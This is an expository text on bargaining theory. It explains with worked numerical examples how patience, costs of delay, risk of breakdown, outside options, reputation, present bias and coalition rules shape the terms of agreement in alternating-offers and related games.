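Suppose that each round of delay costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2, whatever the terms on which they finally agree. Let X be the seller's gain when she proposes and Y her gain when the buyer does. The indifference conditions become

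60 − X = (60 − Y) − 2 and Y = X − 1

Suppose a seller who values a good at 40 and a buyer who values it at 100 take turns proposing a price, and each round of delay costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2. Let X be the seller's gain when she proposes first and Y her gain when the buyer does. If each proposer could ask for exactly what the other side would pay to avoid a round of delay, X would be 2 more than Y by the buyer's cost but only 1 more by the seller's, which is impossible. Whatever gain the seller expects as proposer, working back through two rounds shows that she could ask for 1 more, until she takes the whole surplus. The price is therefore 100 if she proposes first. The buyer accepts because refusing would cost him 2 for the chance to propose in round 2, when he could keep only 1. If he proposes first, the price is 99. If the costs are reversed and the seller proposes first, she gains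 only 1, so the price is 41.

The size of the difference in costs does not matter. A seller whose cost is 1.99 and who proposes first also takes the whole 60 from a buyer whose cost is 2. With discounting, by contrast, raising the seller's factor from 0.80 to 0.81 against a buyer at 0.80 raises her share only from 55.6 to 56.8 per cent. Under discounting, a player loses less from delay as his share shrinks, which makes it harder to reduce his share further. A fixed cost stays the same however small his share becomes, so it does not limit how far his share can fall.

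If the two costs are equal, the two conditions are equivalent and no longer determine the price. Binmore and colleagues report that many equilibria then exist. When the common cost is no more than a third of the surplus (20 in the sale), some of these involve refusals before the players agree. When the costs differ, the player with the lower cost of delay can get nearly the whole surplus. The moderate and predictable reward for patience therefore comes from discounting in particular.

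Rubinstein's general theorem assumes that the more a player gets, the more compensation he needs for a round's delay, which rules out the case of equal fixed costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who could have 10 now would want an extra 1.11 to wait a round, and one who could have 50 now would want an extra 5.56. With a fixed cost per round, both would want the same extra amount.

When the players are risk-averse, the same two conditions hold with utilities in place of money, but the price changes. Binmore and colleagues note that the conditions still have a single solution if neither player is risk-loving.

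### What the result depends on

The seller can offer exactly 17.14 only because she knows the buyer's discount factor and knows that he knows hers. If she were unsure, she might ask for too much and be refused, so immediate agreement would no longer be guaranteed.

Steady discounting means that each round's delay reduces a payoff by the same proportion, which gives the game its repeating structure. Kim and colleagues let the loss from delay vary from round to round and prove that the equilibrium is still unique as long as players are dynamically consistent, meaning that they will later want to carry out the choices they plan now. People who give extra weight to immediate payoffs may not meet this condition.

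*Divisible money.* In an example from Binmore and colleagues, two players divide a dollar in whole cents and have the same discount factor. If that factor is above 0.99, any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium outcome. A player loses less than a cent by waiting one round, even if she expects the whole dollar, so she does better to refuse an offer that is a cent below what she expects. Whatever division both players expect will therefore sustain itself. In the sale, prices in whole units would have this effect once both factors exceeded 59/60, or about 0.983. With monthly rounds, a person with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year has a factor above that.

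Binmore and colleagues reply that the problem arises only if people judge the cost of delay more finely than they judge money, and they think the reverse is usually true. This seems right for a house sale, where a small price change is easy to see and the cost of another day's talks is hard to estimate. Their reply is less reassuring when custom limits prices to round numbers.

The assumption that rounds never run out requires only that the players never reach a round they know to be the last. A distant deadline makes little difference. With discount factors of 0.9 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer, the seller gets 68.8 per cent if the talks must end after 20 rounds and 72.5 per cent if they must end after 21. A near deadline can matter more than patience, since she gets 20 per cent with two rounds and 92 per cent with three.

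The game also assumes that nothing happens between offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds a game between offers that determines what the players earn while they disagree. For example, a union might decide each week whether to strike, and an employer whether to lock the workers out. If the players are patient enough, such a model can have many equilibria, some with delayed agreement, even though both players are fully rational and informed. The length of the delay then depends on the payoffs in the disagreement game, not on the discount factor.

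Osborne and Rubinstein add that their players care only about the terms of the deal and when they reach it. A real buyer may also resent an insulting opening price and turn down an offer that the theory predicts he would accept.

Usher objects to the procedure itself. He sees the equilibrium as a product of imposed rules that are far from bargaining as people experience it, and he worries that such models make bargaining look more determinate than it is. Binmore and colleagues accept that bargainers rarely follow any exact procedure of this kind, though they also say that repeated offers and counteroffers are familiar from street markets and bazaars. They use the game to find out how the outcome depends on factors such as impatience. Usher's objection is stronger against the exact shares than against the direction of the effect. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 who faces a buyer with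 a discount factor of 0.8 gets 64.3 per cent if the buyer opens, 71.4 per cent if the seller opens, and everything if only the seller may make offers. Under alternating offers, though, the seller would get less if she were less patient, whether or not she made the first offer.

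## When do the weights measure patience, and when something else?

Each player has a single bargaining-power weight, but a player's share in the alternating-offers game also depends on who makes the first offer and how long a round lasts. Binmore and colleagues discuss two related objections to the game. The player who makes the first offer gets more just for going first, and a player who refuses an offer must wait a whole round to make a counteroffer, although he would rather do so at once. Both objections are much weaker if very little time passes between offers. In the limit as that time goes to zero, the players' patience also determines their weights.

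### When offers follow each other quickly

Let Δ be the time between offers in years, r1 the seller's discount rate and r2 the buyer's. Their discount factors are then e^(−r1Δ) and e^(−r2Δ), and the seller's share when she proposes first is

x = (1 − e^(−r2Δ)) / (1 − e^(−(r1 + r2)Δ))

When Δ is small, 1 − e^(−rΔ) is very close to rΔ. The top of the fraction approaches r2Δ and the bottom approaches (r1 + r2)Δ, so Δ cancels:

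x → r2/(r1 + r2)

When the buyer proposes first, her share is x times her discount factor. The factor tends to 1, so this share has the same limit. If the seller discounts at 5 per cent a year and the buyer at 10 per cent, the limit is 2/3:

| Time between offers | Seller's share if she proposes first | Seller's share if the buyer proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| One month | 66.8% | 66.5% |
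| One day | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In the sale, the seller values the good at 40 and the buyer values it at 100, so the surplus is 60. In the limit, the seller gets 40 of this surplus and the price is 80, the same as under the generalised Nash solution with a weight of 2/3 for the seller.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent also give the seller two thirds, so two people who both barely mind waiting can get very unequal shares. The limit assumes that the smallest unit of money is small compared with what a player loses by waiting one round.

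The price settles at 80 because whichever side asked to change it would give up first. At a price of 70, a seller who wants 72 would wait up to 1.29 years to gain 32 instead of 30. The buyer would wait only 0.69 years to gain 30 instead of 28, so she can outlast him. At 80, a seller who wants 82 would wait 0.98 years, but the buyer would wait 1.05 years to keep the price at 80. If he asks for 78 instead, he would wait 0.95 years and she would wait 1.03. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* (Dagan, Volij and Winter, 2001) uses this test to define a bargaining solution for parties who share one discount rate. If one party would rather wait for a better deal than take the agreement now, the other must be willing to insist on the agreement for just as long.

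The same limit holds when utility is not money. Let the seller's proposal give the two parties utilities a1 and a2, and let the buyer's proposal give them b1 and b2. Each proposer leaves the other exactly the value of waiting a round:

b1 = e^(−r1Δ) × a1 and a2 = e^(−r2Δ) × b2

Raise the first equation to the power 1/r1 and the second to the power 1/r2. Both discount terms become e^(−Δ), and they cancel to leave

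a1^(1/r1) × a2^(1/r2) = b1^(1/r1) × b2^(1/r2)

The two proposals therefore have the same weighted product. With yearly offers in the sale, the seller proposes gains of 40.99 for the seller and 19.01 for the buyer, and the buyer proposes 38.99 and 21.01. The exponents 1/0.05 and 1/0.10 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so we can compare 40.99² × 19.01 with 38.99² × 21.01, and both come to about 31,940. The product is largest, at 32,000, when the gains are 40 and 20, a split that lies between the two proposals. As offers become more frequent, both proposals approach this split. The limit is thus a generalised Nash solution with exponents 1/r1 and 1/r2, or r2/(r1 + r2) and r1/(r1 + r2) when scaled to add up to one.

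Binmore and colleagues warn against reading too much into these exponents. A seller who values a gain g after t years at g × e^(−0.05t) makes the same choices as one who values it at g² × e^(−0.10t), because squaring positive values doesn't change their order. In the second description, both parties discount at 10 per cent, so their exponents are equal. The product to maximise is still g² × (60 − g), and the price is still 80, but the square now comes from the seller's utility function. A weight of 2/3 therefore measures her patience only if we measure her utility by the money she gains.

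### When the talks might collapse

People also settle because they fear losing the deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the players settle because they dislike delay. In the other, they don't mind delay, but each refusal might end the negotiations. Each game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The two Nash solutions use different utilities and can have different disagreement points.

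Suppose that if the talks collapsed, the seller could get 52 from a dealer, a gain of 12, and the buyer would gain nothing. After each refusal there is a probability p of collapse, perhaps because the buyer's employer might send him abroad. By refusing, each side now risks losing whatever it would gain beyond its breakdown payoff, so the indifference conditions apply to those extra gains, with 1 − p in place of both discount factors. The extra gains add up to 48. If p is 0.1, the price is 77.26 when the seller proposes first and 74.74 when the buyer does. If p is 0.01, the prices are 76.12 and 75.88. As p approaches 0, the price approaches 76, which gives each side 24 more than it would get from a breakdown.

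The exponents are equal in this game because the same event threatens both parties. They would be unequal if the parties disagreed about how likely it is. If the seller put the risk at 1 per cent per refusal and the buyer at 2 per cent, and each knew the other's estimate, the seller would get about two thirds of the 48 and the price would be about 84. Her larger weight would then measure her optimism about the risk.

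An economist who wants to apply Nash's solution therefore has to decide what makes the parties settle:

| | Impatience | Shared risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Utility describes | how a party trades money against delay | how a party trades money against risk |
| Exponents | 1/r1 and 1/r2 | equal |
| Disagreement point | payoffs if the talks go on for ever | payoffs after a breakdown |

Choosing the wrong column can change the answer a good deal. Dagan and colleagues give an example in which two people divide a sum of money and have the same discount rate but different attitudes to risk. Each values a chance p of winning a sum at p^α times the sum, where a higher α means more fear of risk. If α is 2 for the first person and 4 for the second, an even chance of 100 is worth 25 to the first and 6.25 to the second. When the threat is a breakdown, the solution maximises x1^(1/2) × x2^(1/4),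 where x1 and x2 are their shares. The exponents differ only because the two people's attitudes to risk differ, and the first person gets two thirds. When the threat is delay, they split the money equally because they are equally patient.

Most real negotiations involve both threats. Let λ be the rate at which breakdowns happen, so that λ = 1 means one a year on average. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues show that the exponents are then proportional to 1/(λ + r1) and 1/(λ + r2). With discount rates of 5 and 10 per cent, and nothing for either side after a breakdown, the seller's advantage shrinks quickly as the risk grows:

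| Breakdowns per year | Seller's weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 80.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.571 | 74.29 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 70.70 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 70.06 |

If a rival might buy the good in any given month, whether a bargainer discounts the future at 5 or 10 per cent a year hardly affects the price. The kind of patience people show in their savings matters most when a negotiation is long and unlikely to be cut short.

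The disagreement point also changes. It is what each party could expect if both refused every offer forever, which Binmore and colleagues calculate as λ/(λ + r) times the party's breakdown payoff. Suppose the seller can fall back on the dealer's offer of 52, a gain of 12 for her, and a breakdown happens once in ten years on average. Her disagreement payoff is 12 × 0.1/0.15 = 8 rather than 12, because she would probably wait years for the 12. That leaves a surplus of 52 to divide. Her weight of 0.571 gives her 29.71 of it, so the price is 77.71.

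Their rule also covers negotiations over a flow of money. When a union and an employer bargain over wages during a strike, the disagreement payoffs should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. Economists studying wages had commonly used what each side could get by leaving the other for good.

### When a party can leave

In the breakdown example, an accident forces the seller to go to the dealer. Suppose instead that nothing interrupts the talks, but she may leave and sell to him whenever she has just refused an offer. The dealer's 52 is now an outside option, and it has no effect on the price. If the parties are equally patient and offers come quickly, she can get 70 by staying. She would lose 18 by leaving, so her threat to leave is as empty as the threats in the two-round game.

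Under the outside-option principle, an outside option changes the agreement only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. If it is, the other side only has to match it. The table compares this with the older method, which takes the dealer's price as the seller's disagreement payoff and splits the rest equally.

| Dealer's price | Price if the option is the disagreement payoff | Price under the outside-option principle |
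|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 52 | 76 | 70 |
| 64 | 82 | 70 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |
| 76 | 88 | 76 |

If both parties have an outside option that beats what bargaining would give them, they don't make a deal at all.

The principle casts doubt on some uses of the Nash solution. In the patent example, the usual rule gave an owner with a weight of 0.4 a payoff of 34 when she could earn 10 elsewhere, and 40 when she could earn 20. But if her alternative and the manufacturer's alternative of 30 are outside options, and neither side earns anything while the talks continue, they bargain over the whole profit of 100, and she gets 40 and the manufacturer 60. Both get more than they would by leaving, so she gets 40 whether her alternative is 10 or 20.

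An outside option can also hide a difference in patience. If the seller discounts at 10 per cent and the buyer at 5 per cent, the seller would get a third of the surplus by bargaining, and the price would be 60. If a dealer offers her 64, the price rises to 64. It would also be 64 if she discounted at 50 per cent, so the price no longer depends on exactly how impatient she is.

These results depend on when a party can leave. Binmore and colleagues assume face-to-face bargaining, in which a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the opponent always has a last chance to save the deal. They report that Shaked found many equilibria when a player can leave after the opponent refuses, for example by hanging up the telephone. A player can then present an offer as final, and the opponent believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues also find it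 "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions in the laboratory. The strategic prediction, that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise use it, performed well compared with the conventional method of treating options as disagreement payoffs. The two are easiest to tell apart in an experiment when the option is worth about as much as bargaining would give. In the sale, the predictions differ by 15 when the dealer pays 70, but only by 6 when he pays 52.

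A later and broader experiment, Kahn and Munighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), found less support for the theory. It varied the discount factor, the outside options, the probability that the game would end and the identity of the first mover, in combination. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often earned less between them than they could have. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more as well. Together, the two studies suggest that the principle predicts what people agree on better than the older method does, but not exactly.

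### When one side replies faster

The alternating-offers game gives both players the same waiting time. Suppose instead that the seller needs Δ1 to make a counteroffer after refusing and the buyer needs Δ2, perhaps because his lawyers must approve each one. The buyer's cost of refusing depends on his own delay, since he has to wait until his next offer is ready. The same is true of the seller. Their discount factors for a refusal are therefore e^(−r1Δ1) and e^(−r2Δ2), and as both delays shrink in proportion, the seller's share tends to

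r2Δ2/(r1Δ1 + r2Δ2)

If the two discount rates are equal and the buyer takes twice as long as the seller to reply, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus. She gets the same share if neither side discounts but the talks might collapse at any moment, because the risk of collapse grows with the time a reply takes.

A less patient bargainer can get the larger share if she replies faster. A seller who discounts at 10 per cent against a buyer at 5 per cent would normally get a third of the surplus, but she gets two thirds if the buyer takes four times as long as she does to reply. This holds only if the buyer can't reply faster, since he would gain by doing so. His delay might come from a committee that meets once a month, but he would not keep replying slowly out of mere habit.

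### When one side makes more of the offers

Turns need not alternate. Suppose that in each round the seller proposes with probability p and the buyer with probability 1 − p, and that both have the discount factor δ. Let V be the seller's expected share before they know who will propose. If she proposes, she must leave the buyer δ(1 − V), which is what he expects from another round. If he proposes, he leaves her δV. So

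V = p × (1 − δ(1 − V)) + (1 − p) × δV

The terms in V add up to δV, which leaves V(1 − δ) = p(1 − δ), so V = p. Her expected share equals her chance of proposing, however patient the two are. If she proposes two thirds of the time and δ is 0.9, the price is 82 when she proposes and 76 when he does, averaging 80. As δ rises towards 1, both prices tend to 80.

When the discount rates differ, the seller's share in the limit is p × r2/(p × r2 + (1 − p) × r1), where p is the fraction of offers she makes, r1 is her discount rate and r2 is the buyer's. A seller who discounts at 10 per cent while the buyer discounts at 5 per cent still gets two thirds if she makes four fifths of the offers.

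Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, proved a more general result for any number of players who must all agree. In their game, the chance of being the next proposer may depend on who proposed last, and each refusal carries a risk of breakdown. As that risk shrinks to zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach a generalised Nash solution in which each player's weight is the share of rounds in which that player would propose in the long run. Suppose the buyer never proposes twice in a row, but the seller proposes again after half of her own turns. In the long run she would propose in two thirds of the rounds, so the price is 80. Strict alternation gives each player half the rounds and equal weights, and who goes first makes no difference in the limit.

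Their theorem covers only equilibria in which players' strategies don't depend on what happened earlier in the talks. This restriction matters when there are more than two players. Binmore and colleagues describe Shaked's example, in which three people take turns proposing how to divide a cake and everyone must consent to a proposal. If the common discount factor is at least one half, every division of the cake is an equilibrium outcome. The players can sustain a division by expecting that anyone who tries to take more will lose the whole cake to somebody else.

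The right to make offers could justify the unequal weights in job search models that give everybody the same discount rate. A firm that makes more of the offers than its applicants do would have a larger weight even if both sides were equally patient.

### Weights without any waiting

Other games produce unequal weights in a single encounter. Britz and colleagues describe one by Carlsson, in which two players state their demands simultaneously and sometimes make mistakes. If the demands leave some money unclaimed, a fixed rule divides the remainder. As the mistakes become rare, the outcome approaches a generalised Nash solution whose weights come from that rule.

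Anbarci and Sun propose a game that can produce any chosen weight α. The seller proposes a division, and the buyer replies with his own division and a probability p that the talks continue. If the talks end, both get nothing. Otherwise, the seller chooses between the buyer's division and her own demand multiplied by p raised to the power (1 − α)/α.

When the weight is 2/3, the exponent is 1/2, so the seller's demand is multiplied by the square root of p. Suppose she demands a gain of 50 out of 60. The buyer's best reply is to let the talks continue with probability 0.64, which cuts her demand to 0.8 × 50 = 40. He offers her 40 and keeps 20. His expected gain is 0.64 × 20 = 12.8, more than the 10 he would get by giving in, and hers falls to 25.6. If she demands 40 at the start, he does best to let the talks continue for certain and give her 40. She therefore opens with 40, and the price is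 80.

Anbarci and Sun's game gives unequal weights a strategic basis without assigning the two sides different discount rates or modeling an endless exchange of offers. But the number α is already in the rules. To explain why a particular seller has a weight of 2/3, we would still need to know why the square root applies to her.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two players each choose how tough to be. A tougher player gets a larger share if they agree but makes a breakdown more likely. In the first example, each player's share is proportional to his toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the total toughness divided by 12. Both players choose 3, split the money equally and fail to agree half the time. The split is equal because a player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough. Other versions keep the equal split while making breakdowns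 as rare as one likes. A more risk-averse player gets less, and a separate parameter for bargaining strength can also make the shares unequal, so here too a weight can differ from one half when neither side is more patient.

### From a weight back to its cause

Suppose an outsider knows that the surplus in the sale is 60 and that the seller's weight is 2/3. Any of these situations would fit:

| Discount rates (seller, buyer) | Who replies faster | Who proposes | Seller's weight |
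|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | same speed | alternating turns | 2/3 |
| 5%, 5% | seller, twice as fast | alternating turns | 2/3 |
| 5%, 5% | same speed | seller, in 2/3 of rounds | 2/3 |
| 10%, 5% | seller, four times as fast | alternating turns | 2/3 |

In the last row the seller is the less patient of the two. If we know the bargaining procedure, we can calculate the weights from the two sides' patience, but we can't infer their patience from the weights alone.

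A change in circumstances can sometimes separate the explanations. If both sides come to face a breakdown about once in ten years, the price in the first row falls from 80 to 74.29, because the shared risk makes the difference in patience matter less. In the second and third rows it stays at 80, because the new risk raises two equal rates by the same amount. In the last row it rises to 85, because the buyer's slow replies expose him to the new risk for four times as long. Without such a change, a researcher has to measure the parties' discounting separately, or control it by paying them less for a later agreement, and then see whether the more patient side gets more.

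## Does more patience always bring a larger share?

In the alternating-offers game, a player never does worse by becoming more patient. Binmore and colleagues report that this is true of preferences in general, not only of discount factors. A replacement who is willing to wait whenever the original player was gets at least as much. *Patience in repeated bargaining* corrects a corollary in Muthoo's 1999 textbook and proves that patience also raises a player's share when the same people bargain repeatedly.

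These results assume that two people bargain only with each other, know how patient the other is, and each discount the future at a constant rate. If one of these conditions fails, more patience may still help, but it may also make no difference or even lower what a player can expect.

### When only one side knows how patient it is

Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985) studies a game in which player 2 is one of two types and player 1 doesn't know which. Binmore and colleagues work through a version with fixed costs of delay. This version also fits the sale, where the seller values the good at 40 and the buyer values it at 100.

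Suppose each round of delay costs the seller 2. It costs the buyer 1 if he is patient and 6 if he is impatient, and only he knows which. If the seller knew, she would open at 100 with an impatient buyer and at 41 with a patient one, and either would accept. Since she doesn't know, the price depends on how likely she thinks it is that he is impatient:

| Chance that the buyer is impatient, in the seller's view | Price if he is impatient | Price if he is patient |
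|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 100 at once | 94, one round later |
| 37.5% to 50% | 46 at once | 40, one round later |
| Below 37.5% | 41 at once | 41 at once |

In the middle row, the seller asks for 46. An impatient buyer accepts, because paying 40 a round later would save him 6 but the delay would cost him 6. A patient buyer refuses and offers 40, which leaves him 5 better off than accepting. Only a patient buyer gains by refusing, so the seller can tell that he is patient. She accepts 40, because another round with him would cost her 2 and gain her only 1.

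Asking for 46 therefore gains her 6 from an impatient buyer and loses her 2 with a patient one, while asking for 41 gains her 1 from either. Asking for 46 is better if the chance that he is impatient is above 37.5 per cent. If that chance is above 50 per cent, she would turn down 40 while she still doubted his type, so he has to prove that he is patient through his counteroffer. The lowest price he can offer to prove it is 94, since an impatient buyer would gain nothing by refusing 100 to get that price.

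Whatever the seller believes, a patient buyer does at least as well as an impatient one, but never by more than 5 after subtracting what he loses by waiting. The seller's belief about his patience matters far more. If she thinks he is probably impatient, a patient buyer has to wait, pays 94, and ends up with 5. If she thinks he is probably patient, he ends up with 59, and even an impatient buyer pays only 41.

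The table assumes that the seller draws sensible conclusions from a refusal. Without that assumption, Binmore and colleagues find many equilibria. In some, both sides demand the whole surplus for many rounds because each expects to do badly after making the first concession, and the delay doesn't vanish when offers follow each other quickly. Gul and Sonnenschein reject such equilibria. They assume that players keep behaving in the same way until the uninformed side's beliefs change, which makes any delay very short as offers speed up. Binmore and colleagues object to assuming unchanging strategies here, as they do in the basic game.

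Admati and Perry found a more robust source of delay by letting the buyer choose how long to wait before he makes a counteroffer. If the seller thinks he is probably impatient, she asks for 100. A patient buyer waits the length of ten rounds and then offers 40, which she accepts. Waiting that long would cost an impatient buyer 60, his entire gain from the deal, so it proves that this buyer is patient. The wait costs the patient buyer 10, so he keeps 50 instead of the 5 he would get if he had to answer at once. The seller loses 20 while she waits.

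### When either side might be stubborn

A bargainer can also gain from a reputation for never giving in. In the model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), each side has some chance of being a stubborn type, who always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be stubborn. Once the two sides make incompatible demands, the talks become a war of attrition, in which each side can only hold out or accept the other's demand.

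Let α1 and α2 be the shares that the seller and the buyer demand, and r1 and r2 their discount rates. If the buyer gives in, he gets 1 − α1. Waiting costs him r2 × (1 − α1) per unit of time. If the seller gives in first, he gains an extra α1 + α2 − 1. For him to be indifferent between waiting and giving in, she must give in at the rate

r2 × (1 − α1)/(α1 + α2 − 1)

and the buyer's rate is the same expression with the roles exchanged.

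Suppose the seller discounts at 5 per cent a month and the buyer at 10 per cent. Each demands a gain of 45 out of 60, and each is stubborn with probability 0.1. The seller then gives in at a rate of 5 per cent a month and the buyer at 2.5 per cent. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and at these rates a seller who holds out is certain to be stubborn after 46 months and a buyer after 92.

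In equilibrium both must reach that point at the same moment. If the seller reached it first, an ordinary buyer would give in at once. An ordinary seller would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate at which she must give in. The buyer therefore has to make up the difference by giving in at the start with a probability of about 68 per cent. An ordinary seller can expect 0.684 × 45 + 0.316 × 15 = 35.5, and an ordinary buyer only 15.

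Patience helps the seller because even a small chance that the buyer will give in is enough for her to keep waiting. The buyer therefore gives in slowly, so his holding out for a month is weak evidence that he is stubborn.

But a reputation for stubbornness can outweigh patience. If the buyer is stubborn with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the seller gives in at the start with probability 0.6. The buyer then expects 33 and the seller 15, even though she is more patient. She can also lose her advantage by demanding too much. If each side is stubborn with probability 0.1, a seller who demands 54 instead of 45 becomes the side that sometimes gives in at the start.

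If only one side might be stubborn, relative patience doesn't affect the shares. Myerson showed that, as offers become frequent, the parties agree without delay on the share the stubborn type demands, however likely stubbornness is. Abreu and Gul build on this result with a model in which both sides might be stubborn. Discount rates then matter again. Unlike in the alternating-offers game, how quickly each side replies doesn't affect the outcome, as long as both can make offers often.

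A war of attrition also wastes part of the surplus. If the two sides are alike and both demand 45 out of 60, each expects only 15, so on average delay destroys half the surplus.

The familiar split returns in Abreu and Gul's model as the probability of stubbornness shrinks towards zero on both sides at comparable rates, provided the stubborn types' possible demands cover the range of shares finely. The seller's share then approaches r2/(r1 + r2), and delay disappears. If r1 is 5 per cent and r2 is 10 per cent, she can secure this share by demanding 40, which leaves the buyer 20. If he demands 30 instead, he gives in at only three quarters of her rate. The rarer stubborn types are, the more often he gives in at the start. When each side is stubborn with a probability of 1 in 10,000, he does so 90 per cent of the time.

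Both conditions are needed for this exact split. A side is weaker if its chance of stubbornness shrinks much faster than the other's. If only a few demands are possible, the parties usually still settle without delay, but the terms depend on which ones. Compte and Jehiel studied a symmetrical case in which delay persists even when stubbornness is extremely rare.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. Their subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that people build a reputation for toughness, but the experiment didn't test whether the more patient side wins the war of attrition.

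### When patience depends on how far away the payoff is

Many people discount the first stretch of delay more heavily than later ones, a pattern economists call present bias. They may prefer 50 today to 60 next month but also prefer 60 in thirteen months to 50 in twelve. Their plans can then change as time passes, and the usual proof that the alternating-offers game has a single equilibrium no longer works.

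Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, showed that the conclusion still holds. If a given delay hurts each player most when it postpones an immediate payoff, and utility doesn't rise too steeply with a player's share, there is only one equilibrium, in which the players agree at once. The division depends only on how much the first round of delay hurts each of them.

Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.9 in every round, while the buyer's is 0.8 for the first round of delay and 0.99 for each later one. If the seller proposes first, the price is 82.86, the same as if the buyer's factor were always 0.8. The buyer's patience about later rounds does not lower the price. An economist who estimated the buyer's patience from his long-term savings would therefore predict too low a price.

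Present bias also changes what happens when offers speed up. In the standard model of present bias, any delay, however short, reduces a payoff by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 20 per cent for both players, going first remains an advantage even when offers follow each other almost instantly. The first proposer then keeps about 55.6 per cent, and the players' discount rates no longer affect the split.

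The outcome is less predictable if a player minds a delay that starts in the near future more than one that starts now. *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch, 2012), an earlier version of the same work, gives an extreme example. Od and Eve take turns proposing how to split a dollar, starting with Od. Od's discount factor is 10/11 in every round. Eve values a dollar one round away at 99 cents and a dollar two or more rounds away at nothing. In one equilibrium, Od offers her 90 cents and she accepts.

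In another, he claims the whole dollar and she accepts that too. If she refused, she would claim the whole dollar in round 2, he would refuse, and in round 3 they would agree on 90 cents for her. In round 1, those 90 cents are worth nothing to her because they are two rounds away.

She could avoid this by making a reasonable offer in round 2. But Od expects to get the whole dollar in round 3 if he refuses her offer, so he would accept no less than 10/11 of it in round 2, which would leave her about 9 cents. By then, the 90 cents are only one round away and worth 89 cents to her, so she prefers to wait. In round 1 she would like to commit to making the reasonable offer, but she knows she won't make it in round 2. Eve can therefore end up with nothing even though she is more patient than Od about the next round.

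Schweighofer-Kodritsch finds that preferences of this kind can also delay agreement, with the two sides raising their offers gradually before they settle. Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggests that these preferences could arise when families bargain across generations and each generation cares much less about what happens after its own lifetime.

### When a deal doesn't need everyone

With two people, a proposer has to win the other's agreement, however large a share that takes. In a larger group, the proposer may be able to leave out someone who would require a large share. Kawamori (2005), in *Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, studied this in a standard model of legislative bargaining. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if enough members vote for it. Otherwise, the members wait until the next round, when a proposer is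 again chosen at random.

Suppose three members divide 100, and each is equally likely to propose. Member A has a discount factor of 0.95, while B and C have factors of 0.90. If their strategies don't depend on past rounds, their expected payoffs before the first draw are:

| Member | Discount factor | Two votes needed | All three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 32.1 | 50 |
| B | 0.90 | 33.9 | 25 |
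| C | 0.90 | 33.9 | 25 |

Patience brings a much larger share when all three players must agree. When two votes are enough, the proposer needs only one other vote and chooses the player who will accept the smallest share. That share is the discounted value of what the player expects from another round. If A expected as much as the others, she would require a larger share because she is more patient, and nobody would include her. B and C therefore include her less often, until her expected payoff has fallen far enough that all three players would accept the same share, about 30.5. B and C include A in 44 per cent of their proposals, while proposals by A and C include B 53 per cent of the time.

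Kawamori proves that the less patient member gets more when all members are patient enough, they have similar chances of proposing, and the rule doesn't require unanimity. Each member's payoff is then inversely proportional to that member's discount factor.

A's patience raises the offer needed to win her vote but lowers her expected payoff. If her discount factor were 0.90 like the others', each player would need an offer of 30.0 to vote yes, and A would expect 33.3. At 0.95, she needs an offer of 30.5 but expects only 32.1. Evdokimov's November 2026 preprint, *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, examines both the required offers and the expected payoffs in a more general setting, where different coalitions can create different surpluses.

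Evdokimov proves that a player's expected payoff from another round, discounted to the present, never falls as her own discount factor rises. The theorem covers equilibria in which strategies don't depend on past rounds, and it requires two further conditions. First, every proposer must prefer forming a coalition to passing. Second, given any two possible coalitions, any player who is only in the first must be able to move to the second, if necessary in exchange for one of its members, without reducing the two coalitions' combined surplus. Roughly, this means the players must be substitutes for one another.

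Even then, a player's expected payoff before the first proposer is drawn can fall as she becomes more patient. In one of Evdokimov's examples, either of two players can create a surplus of 3 alone, or they can create 4 together. Each proposes half the time, and player 2's discount factor is 1/2. Player 2 must give player 1 a share of 1 to include her, so player 2 keeps 3 either way and is indifferent between including and excluding her. Player 1 gets 3 whenever she proposes.

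As her discount factor rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the value to her of another round stays at 1. But player 2 goes from always including her to never including her, and her expected payoff before the draw falls from 2 to 1.5. If he still included her as often, her greater patience would mean she would demand too much for him to include her at all.

### When there are other buyers and sellers

Competition can remove the reward for patience even when every deal is between two people. In *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games*, Li (2015) considers equal numbers of sellers and buyers who can see each other's offers and change partners. Suppose two sellers have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.85, and two buyers each have a factor of 0.90. Both sellers value their goods at 40, and both buyers value them at 100. If each seller had to bargain with one particular buyer, and making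 the first offer gave no advantage, the patient seller would get a price of 80 and the impatient one 64.

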